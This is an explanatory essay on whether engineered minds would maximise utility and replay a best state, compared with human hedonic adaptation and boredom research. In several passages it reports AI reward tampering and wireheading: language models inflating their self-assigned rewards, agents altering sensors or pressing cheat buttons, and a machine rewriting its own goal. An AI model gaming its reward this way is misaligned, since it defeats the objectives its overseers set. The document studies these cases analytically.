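# Would engineered minds maximise utility and relive their best states? A comparison with evolved human motivation

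## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that an engineered mind, or whatever else succeeds humanity, would find the best state available to it and replay that state for as long as the mind existed. They expect such minds not to tire of things they enjoy, as people do. Someone who plays a favourite song forty times in a week will usually want a different one by the weekend. Psychologists call this fading of pleasure hedonic adaptation.

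In *Value is Fragile*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a mind that has nearly every human value except boredom and spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". Edelman (2018) holds in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness* that reliving good experiences "soon loses its appeal" for humans, because novelty seekers are unhappy when bored. He extends this to any agent with a similar evolutionary or design history, so whether it applies to engineered minds depends on which histories count as similar.

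*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) comes closest to a full published argument. Menezes contrasts designed minds with evolved ones and concludes that a capable enough designed mind will rewrite its own goal into one that any situation satisfies, and then do nothing. Yudkowsky, by contrast, predicts a mind that has a wonderful time for ever. Menezes deliberately leaves open whether his inactive machine feels anything.

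### The terms

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Menezes gives a simple example for the sliding-tile puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and a gap share a three-by-three grid. After *n* moves, a grid in the right order scores 100 − *n* and any other grid scores −*n*, so solving the puzzle in two moves scores 98.

A utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It would choose a certain utility of 96 over a coin toss that gives 98 or −2, because the coin toss averages 48.

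Reward is the number a learning agent receives after an action, and it need not equal the utility of what happened. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess judge who scores a win as 1, a loss as −1 and anything else as 0. The agent sees only what its own sensor reports, not the judge's score. If it alters the sensor to always report 1, it can lose every game and still receive full reward.

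In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, the "value" of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect from it, with later reward counting for less. A chess position one move short of checkmate has brought no reward yet, but its value is high.

Philosophers use the word "value" differently. A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps the agent get something else. For a machine that cares only about paperclips, paperclips are the terminal value and steel is an instrumental one. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that resources have instrumental value for a wide variety of systems, since most goals require matter and computing power.

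Wireheading means raising one's own pleasure or reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal exists to encourage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and colleagues, 2019) analyses the software version. A computer program has to turn information about the world into a reward number, and an agent may find a way to change that program or its output.

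Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, uses the term "farming" for a behaviour similar to wireheading, in which an agent exploits its environment for reward without tampering with its reward channel. For example, an agent that earns reward each time it picks up a key may drop the key and pick it up again, all day.

### The claim in four steps

Written out as an argument, the expectation looks like this:

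1. Engineered minds will maximise a utility function.
2. That function will rate the mind's own states.
3. Some state within the mind's reach is best.
4. The mind will therefore choose to repeat that state.

In some settings the conclusion does follow. Africa and Ting prove a small theorem about an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1. One action, always available, rigs the reward reading at exactly 1, while honest work averages less. Suppose work yields 0.8 at best, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Taking the rigged action forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which sums to 10. Working for one step and rigging ever after is worth at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. The gap is always 1 minus the reward for work, whatever the discount rate, so the agent should never work.

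The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Africa and Ting assume that the agent maximises reward, that the reward is only a reading, and that a perfect reading is always one action away. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, sets up the same situation in a grid world. One tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10 to the 16th power. For a reward-maximising agent, stepping on the tile is "almost by definition" the rational thing to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) adds that an agent that has found such an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop".

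Outside such settings each step can fail without any help from the others.

Herbert Simon held that people do not maximise but satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thinks any sensibly designed mind would do the same, because combining many goals into one score takes so much work. Another commenter replied that people who write a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, goes further and expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions without being told to.

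A mind could maximise utility perfectly and still care nothing for its own states. Menezes's puzzle function rates the grid and contains no term for the condition of the machine. He brings the machine's condition in by letting the machine edit the function so that every state scores infinity. Infinity is higher than 98, so the machine makes the edit and leaves the tiles where they are. This is the weakest point in his argument, because the machine still has the old function when it decides whether to make the edit, and the old function scores an unsolved grid below zero, whatever the new one would score it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals (his name for terminal values), because an agent that keeps its goals is more likely to achieve them.

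There may be no best state. If utility is the number of paperclips, for example, one more is always better. Several states might also tie for best, and a mind could then rotate among them without losing utility. Engineers also don't have to aim for a single peak. David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* proposes a motivational system that runs on "gradients of bliss".

Whether a utility maximiser would keep repeating its best state depends on whether its utility function rates single moments or whole histories. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) suggested that utility might belong to an entire sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, rather than to strawberries themselves. If the first hearing of a favourite song is worth 10, each repeat is worth 3 less than the hearing before, and a different song is worth 8, then a strict utility maximiser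 will switch songs after one play, because the favourite is now worth 7. So boredom is compatible with maximising utility, as long as the utility function includes it. Yudkowsky holds that novelty is a terminal value for humans and that most possible maximisers would lack it.

The claim also requires all four steps to be true, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give all four together about a 24% chance.

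### Three scenarios that people run together

A mind that stimulates its own reward signal needs all four steps if it is to work out in advance that controlling the signal is best and then keep doing it forever. The "state" can be a number in a register, and the mind doesn't have to feel anything. Plain wireheading needs less, since rats with electrodes stimulated themselves even though they are not utility maximisers in any strict sense.

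The claim that a mind would relive one excellent experience requires all four steps, and it also assumes that the mind has experiences and that the thousandth run is worth as much as the first. The strictest case is exact repetition, in which the same mental state or sequence runs again with no difference, not even a memory of the earlier run. Yudkowsky also describes a variant that is easy to mistake for exact repetition, in which a mind keeps feeling that it has just made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. That mind could have a normal human dislike of repetition and never notice a problem, because everything feels new to it.

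The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose utility function counts paperclips. Menezes credits the example to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It doesn't belong in discussions of machine bliss, where it often comes up because the machine is extremely repetitive. The example depends on the step about maximising at full strength but contradicts the step about rating one's own states. The machine repeats its best known method, not a best state, because every repetition adds to the count. Yudkowsky expects it to devote some resources to searching for better methods, and fewer as the search becomes less productive. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes and notes that such an AI isn't trying to have fun. An argument that a machine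 would repeat itself indefinitely is therefore not evidence that it would enjoy doing so.

One of Bostrom's examples combines two of the scenarios. As retold in a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an AI with the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres and leaves them in a permanent "bliss loop". The people are wireheading involuntarily, while the AI is doing a job, like the paperclip maximiser.

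### Where the mind comes from

Edelman's remark about evolutionary and design history matters because the steps are not equally plausible for every kind of successor.

If a mind is designed, meaning that somebody writes down its goal, the programmer can make the first two steps true by design. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A brilliant mind could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks simple goals like that would be easier to build than human-like ones. The thesis therefore allows for a mind whose goal is its own bliss as well as one that counts sand, but it doesn't establish which is more likely. That depends largely on what the designers want and whether they manage to build it.

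Menezes classes neural networks and reinforcement learners as designed minds. That seems wrong, or at least too quick, because nobody writes a trained mind's goal into it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to precede reward, and the resulting mind may or may not care about reward. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to summarise news articles and let its own marks set its reward. Its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. But wireheading did not always stop a model from doing its task. Mistral-7B, another small model, inflated its marks in arithmetic and still got 75% of the sums right.

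Metoyer's agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also had three internal needs, and relieving these earned reward up to a fixed total of 0.75 per episode. In this setup 71 of 80 training runs learned the task, but only 2 of 80 did when Metoyer added a button that let agents cheat by resetting their needs. The button could not earn an agent more than the cap, and his calculations on 200 sampled layouts show that pressing it once or twice and then walking to the goal earned more reward than any plan that skipped the goal. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had not found their best state and settled into it. These are small networks in toy mazes, but they are a clear case where training on a reward did not produce agents that maximise it.

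*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that systems trained on human writing could form several general goals, roughly as people do, rather than a single simple one.

Minds can also arise by further selection, when variants copy themselves and some leave more copies than others. Menezes treats persistence as the implicit utility function of any such process. Individual creatures follow rough guides like hunger, loneliness and boredom, and selection removes the versions of these guides that do not lead to survival and reproduction. Bostrom likewise expects an evolved alien to have recognisable motives related to food, injury or offspring, but sees no reason to expect them in an artificial mind. For the claim to hold for minds that arise by selection, a desire to relive their best states endlessly would have to survive competition with minds that lack it.

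Real successors may not stay in one category, engineered or evolved. A faithful emulation of a human brain would be engineered but might well inherit human boredom, as Bostrom notes. Evolved people could also engineer themselves to relive their best states. Astral Codex Ten's review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* describes safe wireheading as the fallback for anyone who has run out of other things to do. Menezes adds that a designed superintelligence could start an evolutionary process before it edits its own utility function. He thinks this becomes more likely the better its makers protect that function.

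## Why do human pleasures fade?

The usual explanation is that ancestors whose pleasures faded left more offspring than ancestors who stayed content. This selection didn't work by making people want offspring and tire of their pleasures in order to have them.

### Inherited drives

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when its bearers leave more surviving offspring. For most of human history, people who liked sex left more surviving offspring, so the liking spread. They never needed to want offspring for this to happen, and couples who use contraception still enjoy sex. Many people do want children, but very few want as many as they could have.

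Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call it a "seductive error" to confuse the process of evolution with the psychology of the organism. They argue that an organism runs the programs it inherited, which serve reproduction today only as far as conditions resemble those in which the programs evolved. In their words, organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky quotes this phrase in an essay on Read the Sequences and applies it to food. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now have cheap chocolate.

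Unrelated boys and girls who grew up together from infancy in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by an inherited mechanism that dampens desire between people who spent their first years in close contact. Among our ancestors such people were usually siblings, so the mechanism prevented incest. In the kibbutzim it put people off suitable partners, with no reproductive benefit.

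It makes sense to describe a chess program as trying to win, even though it only executes instructions, but the comparison with people is limited. A typical chess program computes a number for how good a position is and chooses its moves by that number. Nobody has found a similar running estimate of expected descendants in the human brain. People have hunger, lust, affection for their children and many other drives, each with its own triggers.

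Selection could also act on how long a pleasure lasts. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, hold that selection shaped all human emotions solely to raise reproductive success. That seems too strong if it covers every detail of how emotions work, because evolution also produces by-products and accidents. Bones are white because they contain calcium, but their whiteness has no function. Fading pleasure could also be a by-product, so an explanation based on selection has to show how the fading would have helped people reproduce.

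### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker worked out such an explanation mathematically in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2007). They treat happiness as a tool for comparing options.

Their model starts with someone gathering fruit. She looks at the conditions, chooses where to go, and brings home an amount that depends partly on her choice and partly on luck. The amount determines how happy she feels, and she chooses the option with the highest expected happiness. Fruit stands for anything that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as health, wealth, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. Natural selection shapes the rule that converts amounts into happiness. The rule rewards results rather than the choice of a particular tree, because the best choice depends on conditions that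 she can observe but that can't be programmed in by inheritance.

Because a finite brain can produce only so much happiness, hers has a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. She also can't tell apart two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, so she picks between them at random. Neither limit would matter much alone. Any rule that gave more happiness for more fruit would rank her options correctly if she could detect every difference, and a steep enough rule would make every difference noticeable if her happiness had no floor or ceiling.

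As a hypothetical example of both limits, suppose her hauls over a lifetime range from 0 to 1,000 berries, and her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 across that range. Today the best bush yields 100 berries on average and the next best yields 98, so the difference in expected happiness is 0.002. If she can't detect differences below 0.01, she may well choose the worse bush.

Now give her a different rule, under which she feels 0 with fewer than 100 berries and 1 with 100 or more. Luck still moves her haul up and down, with a standard deviation of 10 berries. The better bush gets her to 100 about half the time and the other about 42% of the time, so expected happiness now differs by 0.08 and she can tell which bush is better. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best possible rule under their assumptions. As the imprecision shrinks towards zero, the best place for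 the step is the amount that the best choice yields on average. (If extreme happiness is itself costly to the body, the step softens into an S-shaped curve.)

The step has to move when conditions change. Suppose that in a rich season the best bush yields 500 berries and the next best 400. If the step stays at 100, both bushes make her as happy as she can be, so she cannot tell which is better. When conditions persist from day to day, her last haul helps predict the next. In the simplest case in the paper, where conditions drift at random, the last haul is the best predictor, and she is happy only if she does at least as well as last time. With other patterns of persistence, the best benchmark is a weighted average of many past hauls, and she gets used to good fortune more slowly.

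If someone always chooses well, her happiness on a given day depends entirely on luck, because her benchmark already includes everything predictable. Her average happiness is the same after ten good years as after ten bad ones.

Other people's results help set the benchmark because they show how much of her success came from shared conditions. In one version of the model, the benchmark equals her own last result plus the change in the group's average. Suppose she went from 100 berries to 110 while the group's average went from 100 to 120. The benchmark is 120, so she is unhappy with a haul that would have pleased her if she had been alone. If everybody brings home the same amounts next time, the benchmark drops to 110 and she meets it, having got used to her neighbours' success as well as her own.

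If a gatherer's benchmark simply followed her past results, and she understood this, she might do badly today on purpose to be pleased more easily tomorrow. Rayo and Becker offer two reasons she might not. She may be unaware of the effect, which fits findings that people underestimate how much they will adapt. Or the benchmark may depend on what she could have achieved, in which case doing badly on purpose doesn't lower it.

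Rayo and Becker's model shows that fading happiness would help a creature with these two limits. It doesn't show that human happiness evolved this way, and they compare the model with existing findings about happiness rather than testing it on new data. An engineered mind might not have these limits. A computer can store a reward to many decimal places over an enormous range, so one fixed scale could separate 98 berries from 100 and also 400 from 500. That would remove this reason for pleasure to fade.

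### Learning agents that get used to things

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) looked for a benefit of habituation and comparison that doesn't depend on a creature's limited range or precision. They built both into simple reinforcement learners and measured how well the agents did.

Most of the agents lived in a grid of seven by seven squares, divided by walls. One square held food, worth 1 point for each step spent there. A few squares held poison, worth −1, or were traps that were hard to leave. These points were the agent's objective reward, and Dubey and colleagues scored every agent by its lifetime total. What the agent learned from was a separate, subjective reward with up to three ingredients:

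- the objective reward itself
- the objective reward minus what the agent had come to expect from that action, so that a familiar reward counts for less
- the objective reward minus a fixed aspiration level, so that anything below the aspiration feels like a loss

The researchers tried 1,330 weightings of these ingredients and reported the best agent of each type. The table gives average lifetime scores.

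| World | Objective reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching food sends the agent to a random square (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

An aspiration helps because it makes empty squares unpleasant. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has an aspiration of 0.95 in a corridor of four squares, with food in the last one. The first square gives the agent −0.95, so it moves on to the second, which it hasn't yet learned to dislike, and soon reaches the food. An agent that learns from objective reward alone gets 0 until it happens to find the food, so it wanders back and forth.

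Expectations come closer to what people mean by a pleasure fading. They added almost nothing in the two stable worlds but were much more useful when the food moved. After many visits, the agent with only objective reward valued the food square at about 100, because it expected a point per step for the foreseeable future. The agent with both other ingredients valued it at about 1. When the food disappeared, the first agent took a long time to lower that value, while the second soon left to look elsewhere. On this evidence, getting used to a good thing is useful mainly when it may go away.

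These features also hurt the agent's performance in several settings. Too high an aspiration made every square seem terrible, and the agent learned a poor route. Too low an aspiration was no better. With an aspiration of −0.1, an empty square yields a subjective reward of 0.1, so the agent is satisfied with empty squares and will probably never find the food. It somewhat resembles Menezes's machine, which rewrites its goal so that every situation satisfies it.

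In a larger, thirteen-by-thirteen grid, where food was harder to find, some agents with only an aspiration became averse to food. Reaching food sent them back to starting squares they had learned to dislike, and one took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding expectations corrected this, because an agent that expects an unpleasant square is no longer disappointed by it. The average score rose from 132 to 145.

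Dubey and colleagues also had agents choose repeatedly among ten slot machines. When the machines paid nearly the same, all the agents scored about 4,790 in 5,000 plays, but those that compared payouts with an aspiration received far less subjective reward. When the payouts kept drifting, the best agent had an aspiration that rose at every step. It scored 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent guided only by objective reward, but it became steadily less satisfied.

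The comparison somewhat favours the dissatisfied agents, because the agents with only objective reward had no special method of exploring. With ten stable machines of clearly different quality, a standard method that gives extra credit to the least-tried options scored 4,876, while the best agent with a rising aspiration scored 4,796. After a sudden change in payouts, the dissatisfied agents did better than the standard method, which assumes stable payouts. Exploration is therefore valuable, but an engineer can produce it without making an agent discontented. The paper also assumes that an agent's happiness equals its subjective reward, though nothing in the simulations requires the agents to feel anything.

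### How fast pleasures fade in people

Some human pleasures fade within minutes. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several experiments in which people rated their enjoyment on a 100-point scale. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it after three days.

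Repetition can also make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment described by Curmei and colleagues, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each further exposure to a shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the shape was, the gain shrank to 0.03. So people may well enjoy a song more on the second hearing than on the first, even if they enjoy it less by the fortieth.

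The famous study of larger changes in life is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, a comparison group of 22 people who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast, rating them at 3.33, while the comparison group rated them at 3.82.

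The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, well below the comparison group, so the study doesn't support the claim that nothing makes a lasting difference to happiness. People often cite it as proof of that claim, and Curmei and colleagues summarise it in nearly those terms. With only 22 winners, the study could also have missed a real gain of moderate size. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them had returned to an earlier level.

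Later researchers had much better data. *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald, 2007) followed British people over time and found that winners of medium-sized lottery prizes had better mental health two years after winning than before. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Because chance had decided who won how much, the researchers could compare winners of large prizes with otherwise similar players. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking over more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

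This is strong evidence against complete adaptation to wealth. It is weaker evidence on whether a person could enjoy one thing indefinitely, because a lottery prize pays for many different things and removes worries about money that would otherwise return every month. Satisfaction with life is also a judgement, and someone can judge that life is going well long after a new car has stopped giving them special pleasure. The experiments with songs and paintings are closer to a mind replaying its favourite experience, though they lasted only minutes and used experiences that fell short of perfect bliss.

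### Boredom and information

A person can stop doing something pleasant because it has become less pleasant, or because they might learn more from something else. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, propose that boredom prompts the second kind of switch by signalling that there is little left to learn from the current activity.

In the first experiment, 25 Princeton students predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points the closer they came. In some games the numbers clustered around an average that a player could learn. In others the numbers were random, so there was nothing to learn. In the rest, the screen showed each number before the student had to predict it, which made a perfect score easy. Students rated their boredom as they played, and found the games with the answers on screen the most boring, the learnable games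 the least boring, and the random games in between. Across games, boredom was lower where predictions were improving. But it rose over time in every kind of game, even the learnable ones.

In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked, and part of their pay depended on their points. The games with the answers on screen offered the most points, but no student stayed in one for all 100 rounds, as someone who wanted only points would have done. Students stayed longest in the learnable games and gave up easy money to leave games they had already mastered.

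Geana and colleagues then asked whether boredom depends on the available alternatives. Forty students played the same game of choosing between two slot machines for about twenty minutes, knowing that a second task would follow. Students who expected to watch an interesting video rated the game as more boring than students who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The bored students also tried the machine they knew less about more often. This link appeared only in the longer games, which had six free choices, where students could still use what they learned. The video did not change what was worth learning about the machines, so the students' boredom seems to have carried over from one setting to another.

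These were small experiments, and the reported statistics don't quite match the stated samples, since one test implies 24 people in an experiment that had 20. The link between boredom and exploration is also only a correlation. Still, the second experiment tested unusually directly whether people would stay with a reliable reward when they had nothing left to learn from it, and they wouldn't, at least for a few dollars. It doesn't show whether they value novelty for its own sake, as Yudkowsky holds, or have a habit of exploring that usually benefits them.

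### Pleasures that people don't leave

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* sets out an apparent conflict between two standard theories of learning. Reinforcement theory predicts that repeating a reward will increase the behaviour that produces it, while habituation theory predicts that repeating a stimulus will weaken the response to it. For most everyday pleasures, habituation eventually outweighs reinforcement. Electrical stimulation of the brain is an exception, and the results can be very harmful.

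The term wireheading goes back to a 1954 rat experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. Each press of a lever sent a short burst of current into the rat's brain. With the electrode in the right place, a rat would press hundreds of times an hour, and it soon stopped if the experimenters switched off the current. Olds later found sites at which rats pressed thousands of times an hour until they were exhausted. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation. Some of the rats chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

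A few people have been able to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, let a young man known as patient B-19 do so as part of a now notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation. The man pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took the device away. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose electrode for chronic pain also produced erotic sensations. She used it for whole days, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that worked the dial. Two seriously ill patients can't show how common such behaviour would be, but they do show that a person can get stuck repeating the same pleasure.

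The neuroscientist Kent Berridge doubts that these patients and the rats were in bliss. He distinguishes wanting, which makes an animal pursue something, from liking, the pleasure the animal feels when it gets it. Liking is hard to measure in an animal that can't talk, so Berridge studies facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do.

Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions that drive motivation. The rats would have starved next to a full dish, yet they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues, so they still liked food even though they no longer wanted it. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the reverse in 1991, using electrodes of the kind that rats will press a lever to activate. The current made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed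 no more pleasure in the food, and sometimes showed more disgust. Berridge suggests that Patient B-19 may likewise have felt a strong urge to keep pressing without much enjoying any press. Faces are indirect evidence of feeling, but enough different experiments have separated wanting from liking to make frantic repetition a poor sign of happiness.

In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, an agent whose aspiration kept rising pursued ever higher payouts while its subjective reward fell. This is a faint version of the same split between wanting and liking, though they acknowledge that their model mostly blurs the two.

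Because liking and wanting are distinct, fading pleasure also doesn't always lead people to change activities. When habituation makes someone like a song less, they usually want to hear it less too, and play something else. In drug addiction, wanting often doesn't fall with liking. Users report that the drug gives them less pleasure than it once did and that they crave it more, so fading pleasure can lead them to take a larger dose instead of doing something else.

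So adaptation protects people fairly well from repeating a single pleasure when the pleasure arrives through the senses and they have other things to do. Both conditions held for the students in the boredom experiments. The protection is much weaker against a drug or an electrode that acts directly on the brain's systems for wanting, and humans evolved no defence against electrodes because our ancestors never encountered them.

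## Would an engineered mind maximise a utility function?

The usual argument that an engineered mind would maximise a utility function starts from the fact that an agent with contradictory preferences can spend money, fuel or time and get nothing in return. A capable mind should therefore make its preferences consistent, and preferences that are consistent in the right way can be represented by a utility function. Philosophers call this a coherence argument.

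### What consistency requires

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Their result covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, and in its standard modern form it has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options. It either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
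- **Continuity:** suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a day at home, and a day at home to a broken leg. It will give up the day at home for a gamble between the holiday and the broken leg if the broken leg is unlikely enough, but not if it is too likely.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss for tea or cake to a coin toss for coffee or cake.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves like a utility maximiser, and we can work out its utilities from its choices. We can set the utility of the holiday at 1 and that of the broken leg at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a day at home and a gamble with a 90% chance of the holiday and a 10% chance of the broken leg, the day at home has a utility of 0.9.

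### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it certainly worse off. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a trader with circular preferences, who likes bananas more than apples, carrots more than bananas, and apples more than carrots. The trader starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It then has an apple again but is three pence poorer. If it started with £1, it would have an apple and one penny after 33 rounds.

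Breaking independence can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee but would rather toss a coin for coffee or cake than for tea or cake. It holds a ticket that gives it tea on heads and cake on tails, and it pays a penny to change the tea to coffee. If the coin lands tails, it gets cake. If the coin lands heads, it gets coffee and pays a second penny to swap it for tea. Either way, it ends up with what the original ticket would have given it, but is one or two pence poorer.

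The case for continuity is weaker. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of a broken leg, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but it buys the agent a little safety, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales concludes that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity.

Completeness is disputed. Suppose an agent can't rank a symphony against a painting, and still can't when the symphony comes with an extra penny. It might swap the symphony and the penny for the painting, then the painting for the symphony alone, losing the penny. But it can prevent this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness works for the purpose of modelling advanced AI, but notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies this. If Thornley is right, a mind could be safe from money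 pumps and still have several favourite experiences that it can't rank against each other, with no single best one to repeat.

### Omohundro's inference

People can have circular preferences for years without noticing, but Omohundro's argument is about systems that can inspect and rewrite their own programs. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of one of his talks, describes a chess-playing machine whose makers also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the machine has to decide how much each game matters. A utility function settles this by putting both games on one scale. If a game of chess is always worth 3 and a game of checkers always worth 2, the machine will never spend resources to switch from chess to checkers and then spend more to switch back.

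Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, expects self-improvement to make systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He infers that a system able to improve itself will find contradictions in its goals, see that they waste resources it could use, and replace them with a single set of weights. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. So even on his view, designers could in principle build a mind that doesn't converge on this architecture.

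### Would advanced AI bother?

Bales accepts that developers and competition will push AI systems towards competence, but he doubts that this will make them fully consistent. One of his reasons bears on Omohundro's inference. To become consistent, the fruit trader has to give up one of its preferences. Suppose it reverses its preference for apples over carrots. The new version will pay to swap an apple for a carrot, which the present trader would regard as paying to make things worse. The present trader therefore has a reason not to turn itself into the new version, or to build a successor like it. But it also has a reason to change, because each full cycle of trades costs it three pence. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how often anyone offers it the trades.

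Bales thinks money pumps would be rare. To run one, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent against fraud, threats or a better-informed trader, so a system's makers might do better to teach it about the stock market. Achieving consistency by calculating expected utility exactly over a detailed description of the world would also take more computation than any real machine could manage.

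Company boards show that an organisation can be inconsistent and do well. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can be consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards have long used majority voting in competitive markets. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to meeting the four conditions than people do, perhaps because complicated preferences have more room for contradictions.

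Some of these objections have replies. As Bales acknowledges, an agent can face the same losing trades through a run of ordinary events, without any swindler. Other AI systems might also search an agent's code for contradictions much more thoroughly than a human could. These replies support a weaker conclusion, which Bales accepts, that the threat of exploitation will probably push advanced AI somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often or where others try to exploit it.

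The argument for endless bliss needs more than that. The pressure to be consistent should be strongest on preferences about money, energy and computing time, which other agents want and can trade. A mind could be consistent about all of these and still be inconsistent about which of its own experiences it likes best. It would lose little by this, because hardly anyone could exploit the inconsistency.

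### Any behaviour maximises something

We would learn very little even from a proof that advanced AI will maximise utility without further assumptions. Bales points out that even the fruit trader can count as a utility maximiser if it values a banana at one o'clock more than an apple at one, a carrot at two more than a banana at two, and an apple at three more than a carrot at three. These preferences are consistent because an apple at three is a different outcome from an apple at one.

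Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the complete history of what the agent does and 0 to every other history. A mind that replays one blissful minute forever maximises a function of this kind, as does a mind that never has the same experience twice or one that counts sand for eternity. We therefore can't infer that a mind will seek bliss or repeat its experiences from the fact that it maximises a utility function.

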